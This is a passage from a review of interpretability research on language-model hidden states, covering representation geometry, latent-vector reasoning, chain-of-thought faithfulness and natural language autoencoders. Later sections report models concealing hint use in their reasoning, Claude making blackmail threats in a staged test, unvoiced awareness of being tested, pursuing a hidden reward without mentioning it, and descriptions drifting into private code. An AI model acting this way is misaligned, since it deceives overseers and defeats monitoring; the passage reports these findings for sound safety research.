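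Models fine-tuned from the same base model mostly keep its coordinates (Sweeney reports 96–100% retention), so a reader fitted to one may well work on another. But Sweeney found stable matches for only 0.5–3.1% of coordinates between models from separate pretraining runs (Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and two versions of TinyLlama).

The change-of-basis argument uses one A for the whole stream, so it doesn't by itself imply that every layer needs its own reader. The tuned lens works better than the logit lens, which suggests that layers represent things differently and therefore need separate readers.

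### What counts as the same representation

Anyone who claims that two models have "the same" representation has to say which differences don't matter. Yao and colleagues compare three answers:

| Differences to ignore | What they leave unchanged |
|---|---|
| Any invertible A, plus a shift | Whether a linear probe can read a property; which directions lie in the same plane |
| Rotations, reflections, even rescaling and shifts | Also angles between directions, and which states are nearest neighbours |
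| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Also lengths and distances |

Suppose the directions for fear and anger are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Doubling the first number in each gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. So the claim that fear and anger are at right angles is meaningful under the second and third answers but not the first, while the claim that a linear probe can read both is meaningful under all three. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, in which evidence for one needn't support another.

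The architecture only partly fixes the coordinates of queries and keys. Attention depends on them only through their dot products. If the query is (2, 1) and the key is (3, 4), the dot product is 10. Doubling the first number in every query and halving it in every key gives (4, 1) and (1.5, 4), and the dot product is still 10. Many models encode positions by rotating pairs of numbers, which reduces this freedom, but each pair can still have its own scale. Two models with different weights could therefore behave identically even though the angles between their keys differ. KeyDiff, a method for shrinking the key-value cache, uses those angles to decide which entries to discard, so it could discard different tokens in two such models.

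Yao and colleagues agree that when researchers study one set of weights, its geometry is real. But they argue that anyone making a more general claim has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

### What a prediction loss fixes

Statisticians call a property identifiable if any two models that make the same predictions must share it. *All or None* (2024) gives the standard result for next-token prediction. If two models of equal width always assign the same probabilities, and their representations of tokens and texts vary along every dimension, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map. Any linear probe for one model then has an exact counterpart for the other, though the angles between hidden states and their lengths may differ.

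Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, explains that the training loss determines which texts the final state has to distinguish, but not the coordinates of that state. If two texts call for different next-token probabilities but have the same state, no output matrix can get both right, so the loss can't reach its minimum. The coordinates remain undetermined because multiplying the state by any invertible matrix A gives the same loss once the output matrix changes to match.

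The loss also does not constrain any direction that the output matrix W maps to zero. If the final state is (2, 1, s) and W multiplies s by zero, then s can take any value, normalisation aside. This freedom is greatest at the last layer because only the output matrix uses the state there, whereas in earlier layers attention may well use a direction that W maps to zero.

The unused direction becomes a problem for models that reason by feeding hidden states back in instead of writing tokens. In one of Hong's examples, s drifts at random, so the error in forecasting the hidden state is eight times as large after eight steps as after one, even though every next-token prediction is perfect. Training a model to predict its next hidden state wouldn't fix the coordinates. The model could reach zero loss by making every state identical, and then it could predict only how common each token is overall.

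### Do separately trained models end up alike?

Real models never make identical predictions, so experiments are needed to measure how similar their representations are. A rotation hides the meaning of each number but leaves the distances between states unchanged. If models arrange meanings in similar patterns, a large collection of hidden states might therefore be readable with the help of a *different* model. Similarly, someone could turn an unlabelled map of many towns until it matched an atlas, but could not do this with a map showing a single dot.

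Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or from images. Their best-known test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many items the two lists shared. The overlap grew as language models became more capable.

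Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities at once:

CKA = Σ K(i, j) × L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

K and L are the two models' tables of similarities between items i and j, adjusted to average zero. The result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider models score higher by chance, and that comparing more layers makes a high maximum more likely. They corrected for both by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained. The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the overall geometry.

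That conclusion may be too strong in one respect. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA still increased with model size, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. Models agree much less on exact distances than on which points are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a shared neighbour less weight when the two models' distances to it differed. When a 1% difference removed most of the weight, about 6% of the agreement remained. With a tolerance of about 10%, 39% remained.

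Images and text also agree less on fine detail. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, while in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. The overlap stayed steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the two kinds of model share mostly coarse structure.

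Language models agree with one another far more closely. In the same study, six language models ordered the similarities among captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares 23 language models from six families and reports a CKA above 0.7 at matching depths for most of the pairs it shows.

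They also measured how context moves a word's hidden state, for example from "Thinking of the following concept" to a prompt about the feelings the word evokes. Then they predicted these movements in one model from another:

1. In the source model, measure how similarly a test word and each training word move.
2. In the target model, average the training words' movements, using those similarities as weights.
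3. Compare the result with the test word's actual movement in the target model.

If "dread" moves like "fear" with weight 0.9 and like "chair" with weight 0.1 in the source model, its predicted movement in the target model is 0.9 times that of "fear" plus 0.1 times that of "chair". These predictions were clearly more accurate than ones made with shuffled weights, but far from exact. No single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in movements, so one steering vector would miss most of the effect of context. The procedure also needs about 800 words whose movements are known in both models, so it can't work from unlabelled states alone.

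*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) removes that requirement for text encoders, models that turn a whole passage into one vector. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one encoder's vectors into another's without seeing any passage encoded by both. In translations from one encoder to two others, the correct vector was the closest match 99% and 95% of the time. The translated vectors had a cosine of 0.80–0.87 with the true ones, but this is weak evidence of accurate translation, because a baseline that only matched the two collections' overall distributions reached 0.70–0.85 and almost never found the right vector.

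The vec2vec result is the best evidence that coordinates can be read without the model that made them. However, the method needs a large collection of vectors and a second encoder, and someone has to train the translator. Encoders learn to place similar texts close together, whereas a chatbot's hidden states also help predict the next token. The result makes it plausible that a translator could recover a poem's subject from a chatbot's hidden states. It is much weaker evidence that a translator could recover a planned rhyme, which may occupy a small part of the state at a single line break.

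### Distinctions without a name

Translating a state into another model's coordinates helps a person only if someone can say what those coordinates mean. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

Pierucci and colleagues begin with a counting argument. Each property of hidden states corresponds to the set of states that have it, so ten possible states allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 properties. If the states form a continuum, there are uncountably many properties but only countably many finite descriptions, so nearly all the properties have no description. But this is also true of properties of a ball's position on a table, so the argument gives no reason to think that a model *uses* an indescribable property. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these sets are arbitrary and that only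 experiments can show whether a model uses any of the others.

Their examples are hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Expectation violation" would describe it only roughly. For a real candidate, they look for three things:

- Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly, across different texts.
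- Changing it has specific effects that matched random changes don't have.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers, although the structure itself is stable.

The last condition is the hardest to interpret, because the right description may not have occurred to anyone yet. The Othello model's board could have seemed to meet it until Nanda and colleagues tried the labels "mine" and "yours". Tests by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a feature with no clear meaning may also be a product of the autoencoder that found it, and it could be a mix of ordinary concepts.

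A sharper test would have people describe a feature and then use the description to predict where it is active in new texts. Good predictions would be evidence that the feature can be translated. If the predictions kept failing, it would more likely be untranslatable, especially if the same feature appeared in separately trained models and had the same effects in each. Even then, the failures wouldn't prove that there is "no adequate human concept" for the feature, because people might still invent one.

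## What it means for structure never to be externalised

A distinction that people do have words for can also stay hidden, if it never reaches the tokens the model emits. But "the model never externalised it" can mean four different things:

1. The structure shapes the text, and a reader can infer it afterwards. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes Claude choosing a rhyme word before writing the line, and the finished couplet shows which word it was.
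2. The model could state it but doesn't. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" was active inside the model, but the copied sentence had nothing to do with fruit.
3. The model can't state it, even when asked. When Kim and Lee moved artificial words along a vowel direction, models switched from "a" to "an", but their answers about whether the words began with a vowel sound barely followed.
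4. It isn't there. One digit before the end of the Parity task, Xu and colleagues' probe found no sign of the answer, most likely because the model hadn't worked it out yet.

Even in the couplet, a reader learns less than someone who can see the hidden states. The reader sees the rhyme word only once the line is finished, and can't tell whether the model planned it or chose it at the last moment. The reader also doesn't learn that "habit" was a candidate when Claude wrote "rabbit".

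Distinguishing what a model could state from what it can't takes an experiment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind Anthropic's article, finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. The researchers split the vectors for whole concepts into a part built from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the first part of the vector for its choice with that of an alternative, the alternative was among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

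The part of a model's internal state that lies outside the reportable directions can still affect what it writes. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the reportable directions, Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Claude used different parts of its state to name the language and to keep writing in it, so a model's answer about its own state can be wrong about the part that determines its text.

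### How much fits through a token

A token from Qwen3-32B can carry at most log₂(151,669), or about 17.2, bits. One of the model's hidden states consists of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each, or 81,920 bits. Writing out one state exactly would take about 4,760 tokens, and the model computes a new state at each of its 64 layers for every token.

Neither figure measures how much information is really there. A token carries 17.2 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The average is

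information per token = −Σ p × log₂ p

When a model samples from three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the choice carries 1.2 bits of information on average. If the model always picks its most likely token, someone who has the model and the prompt learns nothing new from the output.

The figure for the hidden state, 81,920 bits, is further off because it measures the space the state takes up in memory. As with the key-value cache, the weights and the tokens so far determine everything in it. There are at most 151,669¹⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, so there are at most that many different states after ten tokens, and identifying which one has occurred takes only about 172 bits.

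The plan itself may also be tiny. Maar and colleagues worked with ten rhyme sounds, and picking one of ten takes 3.3 bits, which would fit easily into a single token. So the limit on bits per token doesn't explain why a model's rhyme stays hidden until the end of the line. The limit prevents the model from writing out its whole state as it goes along, but the model could still write out any particular fact, such as "this will rhyme with night", if its training or its prompt led it to.

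### What the output probabilities reveal

Whoever runs the model can widen the channel by publishing the probability of every token instead of just the chosen one. These probabilities are softmax(W h), so, as with "queen" and "king", the log odds of any two tokens i and j depend only on the final hidden state h and the difference between the tokens' rows in the output matrix W:

log p(i) − log p(j) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

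If W is known, each pair of tokens gives a linear equation for the numbers in h.

Suppose the hidden state h has two numbers, and the rows are (1, 0) for "night", (0, 1) for "day" and (1, 1) for "dusk". The model gives these words probabilities of 24%, 9% and 67%. The natural log of 67/9 is about 2, and the rows for "dusk" and "day" differ by (1, 0), so the first number in h is 2. The natural log of 67/24 is about 1, and the rows for "dusk" and "night" differ by (0, 1), so the second number is 1 and h is (2, 1).

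With only "night" and "day" in the vocabulary, this would fail, because (2, 1) and (3, 2) give the same probabilities. In general, W needs full column rank, which means that moving the hidden state in any direction changes some score. There must also be no direction that raises every score by the same amount, since softmax ignores such a change. Qwen3-32B's vocabulary gives 151,668 independent comparisons for 5,120 unknowns, so a trained W very probably meets both conditions. The probabilities then determine the final state, apart from rounding and the overall length that the last rescaling removes. Without W, they determine it only up to an unknown linear map, which leaves the coordinates unlabelled again.

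This has limited use in practice. A service that lists only the 20 most likely tokens supplies just 19 equations, and anyone who knows W will often have the other weights too and can recompute every state. The final layer is also a poor place to look for a plan. While Claude copied the painting sentence, "orange" ranked first at a range of middle layers. In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the rest of "crookedly", which the model was about to write. The final state may keep some trace of the fruit, but the probabilities mostly describe the next token.

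### When a probe beats the model's own answer

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports "externalisation failures", in which a model's hidden state seems to contain the right answer but the model gives the wrong one. "Planning" here means, as in classical AI, finding actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. In one task the model must say which facts change after an action, and in another it must say whether a given fact could ever become true.

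The researchers trained a linear probe on hidden states from Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a candidate answer was valid, then asked the models to judge the same candidates. The probe was right 66% of the time and the models 50%. Together with the published 32% for externalisation failures and 18% for cases where both were wrong, these accuracies imply the following split:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
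|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

The 32% that seems to show a lot of knowledge the models failed to express is close to what chance would produce. If the probe's successes had nothing to do with the models', the expected share would be 0.66 × 0.50 = 33%. The total alone is therefore no evidence that the two are related, although it averages over several tasks and model sizes and could hide a real relationship in some of them.

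The probe also learned from labels showing which candidates were valid, an advantage the models didn't have. It may have learned to compute validity instead of reading it from the states, and the description of the test doesn't mention held-out data. The models may also be capable of more than 50%, since accuracy on yes-or-no versions of six of the tasks was between about 63% and 85% in another comparison in the same paper.

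A later experiment by Huang and colleagues gives further reason to doubt that the model already had the answer in externalisation failures. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete and correct list of the facts that could become true. Before the experiment, they predicted that if the model already had the answer in those failures, the list would help more in the other cases, where even the probe was wrong. The list rescued 14.3% of these other cases and 12.2% of the externalisation failures, a difference well within chance.

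The result is most convincing on the task about the effects of an action, where the probe reached 88% and externalisation failures made up 45% of cases. Even there, the study did not test whether changing the hidden state would change the model's answer. It therefore shows that validity can be decoded from the hidden states, but not that the models had reached a judgement and failed to express it.

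### Models built to reason in vectors

Some models leave their reasoning out of the text by design. Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, skips the token and feeds the final hidden state h straight back in:

ordinary reasoning: next input = starting vector of the chosen token

Coconut: next input = h

A related method, CODI, first passes h through a small trained network. After a fixed number of these steps, the model goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer. This is appealing because a vector doesn't have to represent a single word, so it might hold several possible next steps at once. Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut searches many paths in parallel this way.

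Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether latent reasoning models need their vectors. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with both methods, using six vectors per question, and then cut the sequence of vectors short. On two logic tasks, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no vectors at all. Models that reasoned in words needed 47–98% of their steps. Coconut had seemed to beat models that answer immediately, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same data. The difference in training explains the advantage, so there is no need to suppose a parallel search.

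On arithmetic problems, the models did use their vectors, which were quite readable. One problem asks how long it takes to solve three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Multiplying Coconut's vectors by the output matrix gave the two subtotals and the answer, 30, 40 and 70, as the top tokens at successive stages. When the models answered correctly, the researchers could recover a full correct solution in up to 65–93% of cases, depending on the model. A reader of the output sees only "70", but someone with access to the hidden states can often follow the working. Both methods train on written solutions, which probably helps explain why the vectors resemble them.

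*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes PLaT, in which one network produces a chain of vectors and a separate decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens. The text never goes back into the chain. It affects the chain only because the program stops the chain once an answer appears in the text. The decoder doesn't see the question, so any question-specific number in its text must have come through the vector. But the same vector can produce many different texts, so no single text is its definitive translation.

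So far, reasoning without words has mainly saved computation. With Llama-3.2-1B on school maths problems, PLaT's first answer was right 36% of the time, compared with 55% for CODI and 50% for written reasoning. With 128 attempts per problem, PLaT produced at least one right answer for 81% of problems, CODI for 72% and written reasoning for 93%.

*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces VITAL, a model that decides at each step whether to write a token or feed back its hidden state. The tokens it writes are mostly numbers. On Llama-3.2-1B, VITAL averaged 49% accuracy across four sets of maths problems, against 37% for Coconut. Written reasoning averaged 53% but took about 24 steps per problem, compared with about nine for VITAL. VITAL was also more robust than Coconut to noise added to the hidden states. Writing a number down seems to stop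 small errors from accumulating, so putting a state into a token can help the model as well as its readers.

### Does the chess model consult its vectors?

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, asked what happens if someone replaces the vectors with junk. The experiment trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves after four fed-back vectors, and then used reinforcement learning to reward legal and strong moves. Before and after that last stage, Kshirsagar interfered with the vectors on the same 100 boards and counted legal moves:

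| What fills the four positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random noise of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The model did just as well with the fixed vector and the noise, which contain nothing about the board, so it was not using its vectors as notes on the board. The collapse with zeros doesn't contradict this, because the model had never been given such an input and could have failed for that reason alone. In a repeat on 1,000 boards, using only the later model, removing the positions caused a small but real loss, while noise and the fixed vector still made no detectable difference. Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the weights, not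 the model's use of its vectors.

This result comes from one weak model, which matched a chess engine's best move only 9–10% of the time, about as often as a random legal move would. The board was also still in the prompt, so the model could reread it whenever it needed to. The result might well differ on a task that is impossible without intermediate results, like some of the arithmetic problems. Still, a model can pass vectors forward without any hidden reasoning in them, so an observer could end up searching them for reasoning that isn't there.

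### Does written reasoning report the computation?

Most chatbots that reason at length write their reasoning out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several experiments showing that this text is not a reliable record of how they reached the answer. In some of them, researchers put a hint in the prompt, and models frequently followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Other work it cites found that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. One proposal is to treat the text as working memory rather than as an explanation for a reader.

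In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of finding a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: training a probe on its hidden states, interrupting it and making it answer at once, and having a second model read the text so far and report whether the first had settled on an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

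On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that relies mostly on recall, the probe and the interruption often gave the final answer from the start, long before the reader could find it in the text. On harder science questions, all three methods started near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, they then improved at almost the same rate, so the reasoning seems to have contributed to the answer. GPT-OSS still showed a gap on these questions, about half as large as on MMLU.

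The interruption is especially useful evidence because it requires no trained probe or labels. When interrupted, the model could give the answer, which it hadn't yet stated. The size of the gap depends partly on the instructions to the reader, though, which allowed it to give no answer if the text didn't indicate one. A reader who knew the subject could have guessed many of the MMLU answers from the question alone.

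Some of the extra text does reflect the model's reasoning. Passages of backtracking or sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. But tests of whether the two happened at the same moment gave inconsistent results.

A different test deletes one step of the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2, deleting a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, the answer changed 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. When the answer rarely changes, a reader can't assume that each step was necessary. The written reasoning as a whole may still affect the answer, since a capable model can often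 fill in a missing step from the others.

For many purposes, the written reasoning doesn't have to be complete. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, argues that what matters in practice is how well an observer can use it to detect particular things, such as misbehaviour. This standard is easier to meet, but whatever the observer is looking for must still leave some trace in the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how the model will be graded. By definition, this excludes any such reasoning the model doesn't write down.

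Anthropic found such a case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a staged test that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, the concepts "fake" and "fictional" were active in its hidden states while it was still reading the prompt. The model made the threat only in some of the runs where the researchers suppressed those and similar concepts.

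## Turning activations into sentences

If researchers find "fake" and "fictional" in a model's hidden states, the words could refer to an invented company in the prompt or to a suspicion that the whole scenario is staged. A sentence could make clear which, so they have begun to train language models that take a hidden state as input and write a description of it.

The most ambitious attempt so far comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses three copies of one language model:

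- The **target** is the model under study, and its weights stay fixed.
- The **verbalizer** receives one hidden state h from the target, in place of a token's starting vector, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The **reconstructor** reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ, its attempt to rebuild h.

Training lowers the reconstruction error, and the researchers report the result as a share of variance explained:

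loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Suppose two states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are equally common. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) for the first state and (0.6, 0.8) for the second from their descriptions, the squared error is 0.4 and the share of variance explained is 0.2. With (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), the error falls to 0.08 and the share rises to 0.84.

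The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because gradients don't pass through a choice of tokens. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same state, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

### Why the descriptions are in English

The loss rewards any text that the reconstructor can turn back into the right vector, even if that text is false or written in a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved.

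Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this mainly with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one. Then they trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden state from the summary. The warm start alone explains 30–40% of the variance, and the joint training that follows raises this to 60–80%. A penalty during joint training also discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the way it wrote at the start.

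The instructions slanted the summaries by asking Claude for the four or five features a language model would use to predict the next words, and by telling it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. NLA descriptions often read like accounts of a model's expectations because of this warm start, so their style is no evidence that they are right. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner varied the warm start. Different versions reconstructed hidden states about equally well although their descriptions weren't equally plausible, so the reconstruction score evidently can't be used to separate good accounts from worse ones.

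The descriptions could also contain a code hidden in ordinary-looking English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The researchers tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6, using the couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which had earlier provided evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Opus 4.6 also ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its hidden state at the line break repeatedly mentioned "rabbit", and also mentioned "habit", though neither word had appeared yet.

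This doesn't show that the model had planned the word. The verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can write couplets too. If the hidden state contained only the carrot and the sound of "grab it", the verbalizer could have come up with "rabbit" by itself, much as a probe can compute an answer that the model hasn't. The researchers therefore tested whether editing the description would change the poem:

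1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description.
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original).
3. They added a multiple of Δ to the target's hidden state at the line break, and nowhere else:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

α sets the length of the added vector relative to the hidden state. At 0.5 and above, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Overall, the edit succeeded in roughly half the samples. Some of the others were odd, such as a line ending in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

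So an edit in plain English can change what a model writes several words later. But the experiment is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the model gave up the rhyme instead of planning a new one. The researchers also acknowledge that the vector, which came from a text full of the word "mouse", may simply have made that word more likely. That could have happened even if the model had never planned to write "rabbit".

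In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the direction of the whole hidden state at the line break with the direction rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The researchers suggest that the test may have failed in Opus because the NLA reads the wrong layer, the plan is spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction is too rough.

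Another experiment avoids the worry that steering merely promotes a word. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the hidden state at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Odd answers became much more common, more so than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit didn't name a number, so its effect must have come through something like the model's information about the reward. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

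### False details, right theme

The description of the carrot couplet also quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the prompt. To study such fabrications, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the target's input. Claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to any single detail.

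Lek and colleagues measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One AI judge saw only the description and had to answer questions about properties of the original text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the true continuation from ten candidates. A second judge compared the description's claims with the text.

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
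|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The descriptions are therefore very informative even though most of their claims fail the check. One source text explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA that Lek and colleagues examined gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text is revealing somebody's real name and that the name ends in something like "-zell".

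The last column is harsher than it may seem, because the judge counts a claim as unsupported if the text doesn't state or imply it. The judge would probably count even a correct statement that the model is about to write "rabbit" as unsupported. The check covers a description's claims about the text, and nobody has an equivalent check for its claims about the model's computation.

Findings differ on whether training makes the inventions worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

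Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction test itself is flawed. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify a hidden state, but a false description can identify it as well as a true one. If the verbalizer mentions a certain Korean king whenever a text is about that king's dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to treat his name as a sign of the dynasty. Mentioning the king then helps with reconstruction even when he isn't in the text.

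A similar method gave consistent results. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev developed it independently and found that descriptions could be matched to the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same states better than the descriptions did.

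One possible safeguard is a second reconstructor that wasn't trained alongside the verbalizer and so hasn't adapted to its outputs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores descriptions with both kinds of reconstructor and judges the faithfulness of each claim separately.

The loss can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely states, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose the state is correctly described as "horizontal", which leaves only (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, or 2 on average. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description doesn't lower the expected loss even though it rules out half the states.

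An alternative method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the hidden state, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify (1, 0) as the original. Flow-NLA still doesn't reward truth directly, but on three open models it kept most of the gains in usefulness while unsupported claims grew more slowly.

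An unreliable description can be useful if it suggests something researchers can check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected the cause was training data in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they then found such data.

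### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

The same group used NLAs to look for cases where Claude seems to recognise a test but doesn't mention it. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript. An AI grader checked the descriptions for references to a test, and the transcript counted if at least one description contained such a reference. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, where Claude never voiced suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and under 1% in real conversations with users.

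Nobody can directly observe whether a model "believes" it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of this belief moved in the expected direction. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 tests they tried, though some differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards "this is a test" raised the measure, and steering it away lowered the measure. The steering result is weaker evidence if the NLA read the steered states, because the NLA may have been detecting the added vector.

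The comparison with real conversations is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something specific to tests, though possibly something fairly shallow. For example, the grader counted a remark that a text was consistent with the SWE-bench format, and a model can recognise a famous benchmark's format without concluding anything about its own situation. The percentages also depend on the choice of 50 tokens, so they are mainly useful for comparing tests.

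NLAs also miss things. In the blackmail test, Claude wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even right next to the words in which Claude voiced it. An NLA's failure to find test awareness is therefore poor evidence that there isn't any.

### Readers that answer questions

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models that answer questions about hidden states instead of describing them freely. Their training used about a million examples with known answers, of three kinds:

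- **Instructions:** the model under study had been told to behave in a certain way, for example like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about this.
- **Classification:** the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive.
- **Context:** the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose hidden states it received.
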